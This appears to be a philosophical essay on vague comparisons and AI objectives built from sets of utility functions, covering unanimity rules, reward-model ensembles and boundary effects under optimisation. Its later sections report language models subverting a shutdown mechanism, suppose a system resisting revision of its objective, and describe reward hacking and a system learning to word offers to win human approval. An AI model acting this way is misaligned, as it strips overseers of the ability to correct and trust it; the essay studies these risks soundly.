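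Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, use the kind of hierarchy of sets that Mahtani criticises, but their aim is to fix problems with learning. Their first set contains probability functions over events, the second contains probability functions over the members of the first, and so on upwards. Suppose an urn holds 100 red, blue and yellow balls in unknown proportions, and you draw a ball, note its colour and put it back. Every function in the first set treats the draws as independent, so drawing red hardly changes that set. At the second order, drawing red shifts probability towards the functions that made red more likely.

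Hibshman and Weninger conjecture that if each higher set contains every possible function, almost all the functions at very high orders agree with one particular distribution, which is uniform over the first set. If so, drawing one red ball would raise the probability of red on the next draw from 1/3 to about 0.51. They have not proved the conjecture, but they support it with a simulation of ten coin tosses, in which functions up to the fourth order came close to the predicted values.

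If the conjecture held for sharpenings of "better", it would give a reason for equal shares. It would not remove the boundary at 16, since no function at any order gives a share to a weight outside the first set. "Uniform" also depends on how we measure the distance between members of the set. Hibshman and Weninger use the largest difference between the probabilities that two functions give to the same event, and they discuss whether another measure would change the result. Sharpenings of "better" have no obvious equivalent of this measure, and B(8) was better to degree 0.5 or 0.3 depending on how we described the sharpenings. If nearly all the highest-order functions agree, anyone who acts on them is close to using a single function again, which removes the hard cases.

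### From belief to value

Rinard's argument carries over most easily, since it needs only a series with clear cases at both ends and no sharp line between them. The difficulties about choice are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that Adam Elga raised in 2010, involving two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. Either bet alone is incomparable with refusing it, but taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so refusing both seems irrational. A supervaluationist can treat this like the case of Sartre's student, since on any exact probability of heads at least one bet is worth taking.

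Shares carry over less well, because it is less clear what they mean. When the sharpenings are probability functions, a share can be a person's confidence that a function is the right one, and evidence can change it. If a coin is known to be fair, the evidence even fixes the probability of heads at exactly 0.5. No observation of the two careers would fix the weight on adventure in this way. An epistemicist could still treat the shares as probabilities that each weight is correct. A share of 0.76 would then mean that one should be 76% confident that B(11.2) is better than S, and the boundary at 16 would only mark where certainty begins. But anyone who denies that there is a correct weight needs another account of the shares, and neither fuzzy theory nor the analogy with belief provides one.

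Rinard's partial descriptions do not need shares, but they may not help someone choosing between S and B(11.2). On her view, B(11.2) is better than S if it is better at every weight in some accurate range. Since not every range is either accurate or inaccurate, there may be no fact about whether such a range exists, and so no fact about whether choosing S would be a mistake.

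## AI objectives defined by agreement across a fixed set of utility functions

Someone who can't tell whether B(11.2) is better than S can put off the decision, ask a friend or just pick one. An AI system that chooses for them needs an objective from its designers. This is usually a single utility function, which gives every outcome a number and so ranks every pair of outcomes. Some researchers propose a set of utility functions instead, so that one outcome counts as better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. This rule has the same form as the one for "definitely better", with utility functions in place of sharpenings.

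One reason to use a set is that human preferences may be incomplete. If a person has no preference between S and B(8), and a little extra pay doesn't create one, no single utility function describes that person's preferences. Another reason is that the designer's evidence may fit many functions. Suppose we know only that a person would choose B(9) over S, and S over B(7). Any weight on adventure between about 0.455 and 0.538 fits both choices.

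If the person has one true weight, the set of weights represents the designer's uncertainty about it, and more evidence should shrink the set. If the person's preferences are incomplete, there is no true weight, and shrinking the set to a single weight misrepresents those preferences.

### Three decision rules

Let U be the set of utility functions, A the set of available options, and u(x) the value of option x according to the function u. Three common rules are:

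- Unanimity: x is better than y if u(x) > u(y) for every u in U. The system may choose any option in A that no other option in A beats in this way.
- Best worst case: choose the x in A for which the lowest value of u(x), over all u in U, is highest.
- Smallest worst-case regret: the regret of x under u is the highest value of u(z) for any z in A, minus u(x). Choose the x whose largest regret, over all u in U, is smallest.

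Suppose U contains the weights from 0.4 to 0.6, and the person has three job offers: S, B(9), and a compromise career C that scores 5 for both adventure and income.

| Career | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | Lowest total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| B(9) | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

The unanimity rule allows all three careers, since no career is better than another at every weight. C has the best worst case, and B(9) has the smallest worst-case regret.

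The worst-case rule selects career C, which is odd because at every weight either S or B(9) has a higher total. A stricter version of unanimity avoids this by allowing only options that are best according to at least one function, which leaves S and B(9).

The worst-case and regret rules also need all the functions to share a scale. Multiplying one function by ten doesn't change how it ranks the careers, but it can change which career has the highest minimum or the smallest regret. Unanimity doesn't need a common scale, because it uses only each function's ranking.

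### A precise ordering with gaps

In standard expected utility theory, a person who can rank every pair of lotteries, and does so consistently, acts as if maximising the average value of one utility function. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok dropped the assumption that the person can rank every pair in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). They kept three conditions:

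- Preferences are transitive.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change how they compare.
- If a preference holds all along a converging sequence of pairs of lotteries, it also holds at the limit.

Suppose a person's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes are reflexive, transitive and continuous and satisfy the independence axiom, but may be incomplete. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that there is then a set U of utility functions such that the person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q under every function in U.

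This version of unanimity is slightly less strict because it allows ties. B(11), which ties with S at a weight of 0.6, now counts as better than S.

Different sets can produce the same ordering. A career's total at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is a weighted average of its totals at those two weights, so the functions for 0.4 and 0.6 alone produce the same ordering as the whole range. Removing 0.5 from the set therefore doesn't affect the ordering, but adding 0.61 does.

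The ordering is partial because it leaves some pairs unranked, but it is precise because there is always a definite answer to whether one option is at least as good as another. S and B(10.9) are definitely incomparable, and B(11.1) is definitely better than S. This is Broome's hard indeterminacy with exact boundaries, though Broome didn't believe such boundaries exist.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem doesn't give us a reason to believe that a person's set of utility functions has a sharp boundary. They derive a sharp set by assuming that it is always definite whether the person finds one lottery at least as good as another, which is doubtful near the edge of the set. An AI system's objective can easily satisfy this assumption because its designers write the objective down, but they then have to decide where the set ends, and we can ask what justifies their decision.

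### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gave an early argument for objectives that leave some pairs unranked. He began with population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations satisfies certain conditions that most people find compelling. In some of these proofs, the conditions form a cycle, where each requires one possible world to be better than the next, and the last requires the final world to be better than the first. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to drop one of the conditions in a system that makes high-stakes decisions, such as allocating doctors' time, while people disagree so much about which to drop.

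He proposed letting the system treat some of the comparisons as open, and proved that at least two in each circle must be open. If only one were open, the others would form a chain that also ranked the remaining pair.

Alternatively, the system can assign probabilities to complete rankings. If a circle contains n conditions, every complete ranking violates at least one of them, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1. At least one condition is therefore violated with probability 1/n or more, which is 25% for a circle of four.

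Eckersley thought the main difficulty was deciding what a system should do when its options are incomparable. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He thought none of these was ideal. If the system can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could take the most likely one when its lead over the runner-up exceeds some margin δ, and otherwise ask for supervision.

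In his partial order, a list of conditions plays the role that the set of utility functions plays elsewhere, and each condition is either on the list or not. He justifies the conditions by their intuitive appeal. He suggests learning the probabilities from the judgements of many people, but gives no value for δ.

He also conjectured that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower other agents, while those with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He supports this by comparison with totalitarian politics, which he thinks often rests on moral certainty. This analogy between people and machines is suggestive, but he offers no proof.

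### A robot that learns two utility functions

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that safe systems have to represent incomplete preferences. It uses the assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from the person's choices. The robot can carry out its proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows the proposal or switches the robot off.

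At first they assume that the person has one utility function but may choose wrongly at random, especially between options of similar value. The results depend on whether the person makes such mistakes and whether the robot is uncertain about the person's utility:

- If the person makes no mistakes and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
- If the person makes no mistakes and the robot is certain, deferring is as good as the best alternative.
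- If the person makes mistakes and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If the person makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain, it depends on the details.

Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations. In each one, the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three methods that represented uncertainty led to decisions similar to one another, and the most exact method came closest to the optimal decisions.

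Developers who train language models on human judgements usually make people pick one of two answers, even if the answers seem incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person has two utility functions, which we can take to be adventure and income, and that when forced to choose, the person combines them using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose the weight on adventure averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Between S and B(9), this person picks B(9) about 78% of the time. A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat the other 22% of choices as mistakes, although the person's two utility functions never changed. If the robot is also certain about the utility function, it will never defer.

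Their remedy is to let people answer that both options are acceptable, and to let the robot compare options by unanimity. They prove that, if the person makes no mistakes, no alternative is then better than deferring according to both functions.

This result is weaker than the earlier one. If the person's two utility functions disagree about the proposal, carrying it out isn't dominated either, so unanimity doesn't require the robot to ask. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot remains undecided and takes no action in such cases, but unanimity alone doesn't imply that rule.

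The paper uses two functions "for simplicity", but acknowledges that a person may have more. The robot learns the functions, and in one example it recovered both from 100 choices among 60 options. The functions in the set therefore depend on the data, but the modeller chooses how many there are.

Allowing people to answer "both" may also only replace one forced choice with another. Someone comparing S with B(11.2) must now say either that B(11.2) is better or that both are acceptable, and may be unsure which. The robot can treat this person's changing answers as noise, but Benavoli and colleagues objected to treating answers that way when people had to choose between incomparable options.

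Requiring unanimity doesn't guarantee that a robot will shut down when instructed. Suppose one of two utility functions measures whether the robot obeys shutdown instructions, and the other measures how well it does its task. Evading shutdown to finish the task is worse than shutting down on the first function and better on the second, so the two options are incomparable and the robot may choose either.

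Including a bonus for obedience in a single utility function doesn't work reliably, because the total value of enough tasks can exceed any finite bonus. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank obedience strictly first, so that the robot considers the task only when two options are equally obedient. Such preferences violate the continuity condition in the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, so unanimity over a set of ordinary utility functions can't represent them. Benavoli and colleagues admit that strict priority is harder to apply to vaguer rules. For example, a strict ban on killing might stop a robot from ever driving a car.

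### Asking questions to shrink the set

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier study systems that know how their actions change the world but not exactly how good the results are. The system starts with an upper and a lower limit on each reward and chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. It then asks the user whether a particular reward is above a certain number. Each answer rules out some reward functions, and the questions can stop once the worst-case regret is small enough.

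A similar procedure works for the three job offers. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, B(9) has the smallest worst-case regret, 0.8. We could ask the person to choose between S and B(8). If they choose B(8), the weight must be below 0.5, and B(9) is the best career at every remaining weight. If they choose S, the weight must be above 0.5, and S now has the smallest worst-case regret, 0.5. One question can therefore settle the choice even though the weight remains uncertain.

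Here, fitting everything the person has said is a good reason to include a function in the set. The designer still has to choose the starting limits and how much regret to accept. Those choices matter less than the ends of the set did before, because further questions can correct limits that are too wide, though not limits that are too narrow.

But the method assumes the person has an answer to each question. Someone with incomplete preferences has no true answer to the question about S and B(8). If they pick one anyway, the system will discard half the set because of an arbitrary choice.

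### Training against several reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the danger of this method as making decisions with a misspecified model. Even a reward model that fits its data well may be unreliable for the unusual responses that the language model learns to produce. After a certain point, the scores keep rising while the quality of the responses falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

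An ensemble of reward models is a small set of utility functions that developers can train against. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean score;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

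Because human judges are expensive, the experiments used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in their place. It labelled the training data for much smaller reward models, most of them with 44 million parameters. In some runs, 25% of the data was deliberately mislabelled, since human judges often disagree about that much. A language model was then optimised, either by picking the best-scoring of up to 12,500 responses or by reinforcement learning.

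When used to pick the best-scoring response, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the mean score still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, but the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules needed a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

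Coste and colleagues usually used ensembles of five models, trained on the same data and differing only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They defend giving every model all the data on the grounds that models trained on less performed worse. They also ran tests intended to show that their results are robust to ensemble size. But models that differ only by seed don't represent different things a person might value. Their disagreement is evidence about where the data leave the answer open, but it doesn't distinguish a hard choice from a lack of data.

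These rules also give every response a single number, so any two responses can be compared. Taking the minimum for each response is stricter than the worst-case rule for whole plans, because the lowest score can come from a different model each time. It is still compatible with unanimity, since if every model scores one response higher than another, that response also has the higher minimum.

The variance penalty can conflict with unanimity. Suppose two reward models score response X at 5 and 10, and both score response Y at 4.9. With λ at 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues found best, the penalty lowers X's mean score from 7.5 to 4.375, while Y stays at 4.9 because its scores don't vary. Training would then favour Y, even though both models score X higher.

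*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this with an imagined adversary who lowers the reward as far as possible but is penalized for departing from what the ensemble implies. The parameter β sets the size of this penalty, and the resulting reward is −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where E is the average over the ensemble's scores r. This approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches 0. The variance penalty gives exactly this reward only if the scores are normally distributed, with λ equal to 1/(2β).

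With β at 1, the exact formula gives X a score of about 5.69. The variance penalty gave 4.375, which is lower than either model's score. The exact formula also never conflicts with unanimity, because raising every model's score raises the result.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that developers set β from the penalty for drift that they already use in training, instead of tuning λ separately. The two numbers are equated for simplicity, according to the paper, so this default is more convenient than justified. Hahami and colleagues also note that the variance estimated from only five models typically has an error of about 71%, so an ensemble that small can show that its members disagree but gives a poor measure of how much.

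In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues asked how much the members of an ensemble differ. Hahami and colleagues cite the paper's finding that the worst-case rule can do worse than the mean if the ensemble is too small or its members are too similar. Eisenstein's team also found that ensembles work better if their members already differ before reward training, but that even then the members share some errors.

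Limited compute also restricts what goes into the set. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less compute because their members share most of one network. Some have separate output layers, while others use LoRA, which trains small additions to a frozen network. One comparison found the LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking.

The set can also be defined by a limit on error instead of a list of models. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), it contains every reward function whose error is within a bound B. A response's worst-case reward is its estimated reward minus √B times a measure of how far the response is from ordinary ones. This set covers many possible errors that five models might miss, but B is still an exact limit, like 0.6 in the career example.

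Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested how much the choice of models in an ensemble matters. They fixed five evaluator models in advance and tried all 31 possible ensembles, from single models to the full five. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 maths problems, and for every problem, each ensemble picked the answer with the best combined score. They used 120 of the problems for the final test.

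The full panel of five evaluators picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated the quality of its chosen answers less. The way of combining the scores made little difference. Taking the mean gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, and using either the minimum or the variance penalty gave one for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The test was narrow, because only 3% of the answers were correct and 59% of the problems had no correct answer to pick. A pilot that used such scores for training was too small to show whether they helped.

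Afrin and Shihab also prove that evaluators' scores can't reveal an error they all share. If five evaluators all overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if long answers really were that much better. If their errors are only partly shared, with an average correlation of 0.5, averaging the five scores reduces the error only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent scores would. In one of their tests, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

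For a supervaluationist, agreement among all the admissible sharpenings guarantees truth, but five reward models that all rank one response higher may all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab tested every panel, which shows whether the result depends on which of the five they include. To find out whether the five were the right ones, they would need independent evidence about quality, such as the correct answers to the maths problems.

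## What optimisation does at the boundary of the set, and the proposed remedies

Someone who treats a crisp set of utility functions as a model can call its exact ends artefacts and not rely on it for careers near the edge, like B(11.2). This doesn't help with an AI system that acts on the set. If the rest of its objective pushes it towards the edge, its choices will depend on the same ends that the modeller regards as artefacts.

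### The cheapest offer that passes

Suppose a firm wants to recruit people who could otherwise take the adventurous career S, and an AI system sets the pay for the firm's secure job. To protect applicants, the designers allow only offers that are better than S at every weight on adventure from 0.4 to 0.6. The system chooses the cheapest of these offers.

B(y) passes when y is above 11, so if pay rises in steps of 0.01, every applicant gets an offer of 11.01. At a weight of 0.6, accepting the offer leaves the applicant better off by 0.004. At 0.61, the offer totals 5.51 and S totals 5.66, so the applicant would do better to refuse.

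If offers are spread evenly from 0 to 30, only about 1.3% have this defect, namely those between 11 and about 11.4, which pass at 0.60 and fail at 0.61. A system that picked at random among the passing offers would choose one of these about 2% of the time, but the cost-minimising system always does, because the cheapest passing offer is next to the edge.

The effect gets stronger as the system searches more offers. Suppose the available offers fall at random points between 0 and 30. If there are ten, the cheapest one that passes will fail at 0.61 about 12% of the time. If there are a hundred, it will fail about 72% of the time, and with a thousand it is almost certain to fail.

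This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for it. Here the measure is "better than S at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6" and the target is "clearly better than S". The two agree about nearly all offers, but cutting pay as far as the measure allows selects the few on which they may differ. Overoptimisation of reward models follows the same pattern. The philosophers who worry about sharp boundaries don't make this connection, so it is an inference from the arithmetic and not an established result.

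Optimisation also affects how designers should test a set. On randomly chosen offers, ending the weights at 0.60 or 0.61 gives the same verdict about 99% of the time, so designers who tested only on those offers might conclude that the exact endpoint hardly matters. They need to test the set on the offers that the system would make.

The example has two limits. The edge matters this much only because the system's goal conflicts with protecting the applicants. A system that tried to raise pay would move away from the edge. The loss is also small just past the edge, about 0.15 points at a weight of 0.61, though it grows to 1.5 points at 0.7. But the errors don't cancel out across applicants, because the system makes every applicant the lowest offer it can.

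### Too many vetoes

Under the unanimity rule, the obvious response of adding more functions to the set can only stop options from counting as better. When the admissible weights spread outwards by constant steps, they eventually ruled out every trade-off between adventure and income.

Adding a single function can have the same effect. If it ranks jobs only by holidays, and the secure job offers one day fewer than S, no salary can make the secure job better than S on every function.

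Vetoes can also block many improvements when each function is fairly reliable. Suppose an option is an improvement, and each function independently has a 90% chance of ranking it as one. Five functions will all rank it as one 59% of the time, twenty 12% of the time, and fifty less than 1% of the time. Real functions overlap, so they would block fewer improvements than this, but the more they overlap, the less protection each new one adds.

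The effect of a veto also depends on the default. If the system must leave things as they are unless every function favours a change, a wide set stops it from acting. If the system may choose any option that no other option beats on every function, a wide set permits more options. For example, if the weights run down to 0.05, B(2.5) is permissible because it is better than S at that weight, even though it gives up six points of adventure for half a point of income. A firm that wants to minimise costs would benefit from a set this wide.

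Very wide sets can make learning impossible too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem, called belief inertia, for sets of probability functions. Suppose someone's probabilities for a hypothesis cover everything from 0 to 1. Ordinary evidence moves each probability in between, but together they still cover the whole range. Peter Walley, a statistician who developed the theory of such sets, accepts this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and points out that learning is possible with sets only slightly narrower. If designers represented their uncertainty about an applicant's weight with the widest possible set of probability functions, and applicants sometimes chose by mistake, no record of their choices would narrow the set.

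### A safety margin

Designers could instead extend the range of weights slightly past the last one they think reasonable. If they extend it to 0.65, the cheapest passing offer rises to 13.15. The system would still choose an offer that only just passes, since this one fails at 0.66, where it totals 5.79 and S totals 5.96.

A margin can still be useful. People who can't say whether 0.61 is an admissible weight for adventure may all agree that 0.75 is too high. Designers then only need to find a weight clearly beyond the last admissible one, without knowing exactly where the last one is. "Clearly beyond" is vague too, but designers have many weights to choose from and can pick one that everyone agrees is too high.

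Ending the weights at 0.75 to leave a margin raises the cheapest offer that passes to just above 20. If the firm can't afford that, it makes no offer, even to applicants who would have been happy with 14. The designers have to weigh those lost offers against the risk of bad offers.

A cost-minimising system picks an offer at the edge of the set, so designers can judge a set by that offer. If the weights end at 0.65, they can ask whether they would be content for every applicant to receive exactly 13.15. They may be able to answer without knowing where the admissible weights stop.

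### Matching the set to the stakes

One margin is unlikely to suit every decision. A set wide enough for choosing a career for life would be much too cautious for choosing a six-month placement. In the decision theorist Brian Hill's alternative, the size of the set depends on how much is at stake.

Hill (2012), in *Confidence in preferences*, replaces a single set of rankings with a nested family of sets. A person is more confident in a preference if it holds throughout a larger set. A separate function, the "cautiousness coefficient", assigns a set to each level of importance, with larger sets for more important decisions.

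Hill's rule is to choose an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative on every ranking in the relevant set. If no option qualifies, the person defers the decision. The table applies the rule to the careers, using three illustrative sets.

| Decision | Weights used | Choose B(y) when y is | Defer when y is | Choose S when y is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month placement | 0.45 to 0.55 | above about 9.3 | between | below about 6.9 |
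| Five-year contract | 0.4 to 0.6 | 11 or above | between | 6 or below |
| Career for life | 0.3 to 0.7 | 16 or above | between | below about 4.6 |

If a person cannot defer the choice, Hill's rule selects the option they are most confident in choosing. Someone who must choose between S and B(12) for life would take B(12), because the middle set favours it and the largest set favours neither.

In Hill's example, a household can try a new way to encourage recycling on a hunch, but a national government needs more confidence in the same method. Hill (2013) describes a governor who relies on a probability estimate when deciding about a factory, but not when deciding about genetically modified crops, where a mistake could be more serious. In Hill (2016), *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, a person's preferences are indeterminate exactly when their confidence in the relevant beliefs falls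 short of what the stakes require. On this approach, S and B(12) could be comparable for a short contract and incomparable for a lifetime.

Hill argues in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018) that experts should say how confident they are in each judgement, and policymakers should say how cautious to be. A single fixed set mixes the two, so nobody can tell whether a wide set reflects poor evidence or a cautious designer. Keeping the two apart would also improve the design of AI objectives, because a designer asked why the weights end at 0.6 could give separate reasons about evidence and about caution.

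The experts only have to say which judgements they are more confident in, without supplying numbers. Nested sets therefore avoid a problem with giving each sharpening a share, because one set still lies inside another if we describe the sharpenings by exchange rates instead of weights.

Hill also suggests that nested sets could refine Broome's theory by adding degrees of truth, but each set would still have exact boundaries. A system under pressure to cut costs may also exploit the level of importance, which Hill's 2012 theory takes as given. The firm in the example could save money by offering a series of six-month placements at 9.34 instead of a career at 16.

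One of Hill's examples shows the same difficulty. An urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. Someone might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million if the next ball is black, but pay much more than 10 cents for the same bet with a $1 prize. Hill proves that bettors whose caution grows with the stakes in the way his theory describes can't be led into a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose, though, that this bettor would pay 25 cents for the small bet. A million small bets on the same ball would cost $250,000 and pay exactly what the large bet pays. If offered the small bets one at a time, the bettor could accept them all, even though they would refuse the large bet at that price. To prevent this, designers would have to measure the stakes of the whole series, which requires deciding which choices belong to it.

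If the rankings come from several people, agreement between them can also mislead. Two advisers might both recommend a job, one because she thinks it is dull but pays well, the other because he thinks it pays badly but is exciting. Economists call this spurious unanimity. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, proposes a rule for combining experts' confidence that avoids the spurious unanimity that standard ways of combining their probabilities produce. An AI system that searches for options everyone approves is likely to find such cases if there are any, which is a further reason not to treat unanimous approval as proof.

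### Gradual penalties

Another remedy is to admit every weight but let extreme ones count for less. Economists use a rule of this type called variational preferences. As Hill describes it, the rule takes an option's expected utility under each probability function, adds a number, and judges the option by the lowest total. The number is larger for less plausible functions, so they are less likely to determine the lowest total.

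We can adapt this to the firm's offers. Let g(w) = (y − 2) − w(y + 4) be the amount by which B(y) beats S at weight w. The system may make the offer if g(w) + k(w − 0.5)² is above zero at every weight between 0 and 1. The added term lets B(y) lose to S by more at weights further from 0.5, and k sets how fast this allowance grows.

| k | Cheapest acceptable offer is just above |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 |
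| 37.5 | 11 |
| 30 | 12.6 |
| 25 | 16 |

With k at 37.5, the system makes the same offer as with the crisp set from 0.4 to 0.6. The weights no longer have an edge, but the offers still do, because the rule has to allow or forbid each one. The position of that edge now depends on k. Hill notes a similar result from macroeconomics, where for some decision problems choosing by the worst case over a crisp set leads to the same choices as a variational rule.

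The penalty still has the clear advantage of taking account of what happens at weights outside 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose the secure job has a one-point drawback that matters only to people whose weight on adventure is above 0.6. The crisp set would still approve B(11.01), but the penalty rule with k at 37.5 would reject it because the loss at weights around 0.7 would exceed the allowance. Eckersley similarly suggested measuring how seriously an action violates each ethical constraint instead of treating all violations as equally serious.

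The penalty rule, like the worst-case and regret rules, requires all the functions to share a scale. Hill objects that the penalties in variational preferences reflect a person's attitude to uncertainty as well as their beliefs, and that experts find it harder to give numbers than to compare judgements.

### Referral and revision

Designers could also send the doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the system may make any offer that beats S at every weight up to 0.65, may not make one that fails to beat S at 0.55, and must ask about the rest. It then has to ask about offers from 9.34 to 13.14.

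These limits are exact too, but a mistake about the lower one is less serious. If the designers set it slightly too low, a person has to consider an offer that the system could have rejected. The upper limit needs more care because nobody checks offers above it. Whether the system settles at the upper limit depends on the cost of asking. If asking is free, the system can refer the cheapest referable offer to someone every time, so a person makes every decision. If asking costs the firm as much as four points of pay, the system never asks, since it could save at most 3.81 points, and every applicant gets 13.15.

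The person may not know the answer either. Hill (2018), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, says that economists normally explain deferral by differences in information, but he starts from a simpler maxim, "If you're not sure, say so." His 2012 paper gives the example of a judge who treats a difficult case as fit for appeal without expecting a higher court to do any better. If it is vague whether B(11.2) is better than S, the applicant has no hidden answer to reveal. But it is the applicant's career, so if either choice is permissible, the applicant should make it.

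Eckersley warns that people often miss important ethical principles, can make chains of decisions with bad results, and may not question decision-support tools enough. Optimisation may also put pressure on the person. If the firm rewards the system for approvals, the system may learn which descriptions of a low offer get a "yes". The person's approval is then the measure, so Goodhart's law applies to it too.

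Leaving the set open to revision is useful if mistakes are found quickly and can be reversed. Designers who learned that many applicants regretted accepting 11.01 could extend the range of weights. But a system that planned ahead might have a reason to prevent that change, because by its present objective, extending the range to 0.65 only makes each offer about 2.14 points more expensive.

Some indirect evidence supports this worry. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's instructions, which normally take priority, than when it was in the user's message. The evidence is indirect because the experiment tested shutdown rather than a change of objective. A system that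 was uncertain about what people want, like the robot in the assistance game, would have less reason to resist.

### When a stipulated line is reasonable

Many arbitrary lines are sensible. In many countries, people legally become adults at 18. Judgement doesn't mature overnight, but courts and banks need to know whom to treat as an adult, and a date of birth is easy to check. A designer could defend 0.6 in the same way, by saying that the system needs some limit and that 0.6 is as good as nearby values.

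The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on imprecise probabilities gives a similar defence of stopping at a set of probability functions instead of going on to sets of sets. More complicated models are harder to use, so a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. Someone who calculates the path of a cannonball can ignore the moon's gravity, but someone who predicts the tides can't. A crisp set may be good enough for a system that compares whatever jobs happen to come up, since few of them will be near the edge. For the cost-minimising system, the edge determines every offer, so ignoring its vagueness is harder to justify.

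The age of majority also works partly because nobody can turn 18 sooner by trying. When people can choose their side of a line, they tend to gather next to it, for example by arranging to earn just less than the income at which a tax begins. Even the age of majority causes trouble if somebody searches for people just past it. A lender looking for the least experienced customers it may legally lend to would advertise to 18-year-olds, and a legislature might then need extra rules to protect them.

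A stipulation can settle which offers the system may make without asking, but not which job is better, just as it couldn't settle the comparison of Chang's finger paintings. A designer who presents the line only as a limit on what the system may do doesn't have to claim that 0.60 is an admissible weight and 0.61 is not.

Whether the limit is good then depends on what happens, if it is slightly wrong, in the cases the system will actually choose. In the career example, if the reasonable weights run up to 0.62, an applicant who accepts 11.01 loses at most 0.3 points, so a designer could defend a limit of 0.6 even for the cost-minimising system.

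The defence is much weaker if the set is a list of separate functions, such as one for pay, one for adventure and one for physical safety. Leaving safety off the list is a much bigger change than moving a limit from 0.61 to 0.60, because the system could then save money by making the job dangerous, and the job would not score lower on any function in the set. The designer would have to justify the omission, and could not do so by saying that the list had to stop somewhere.
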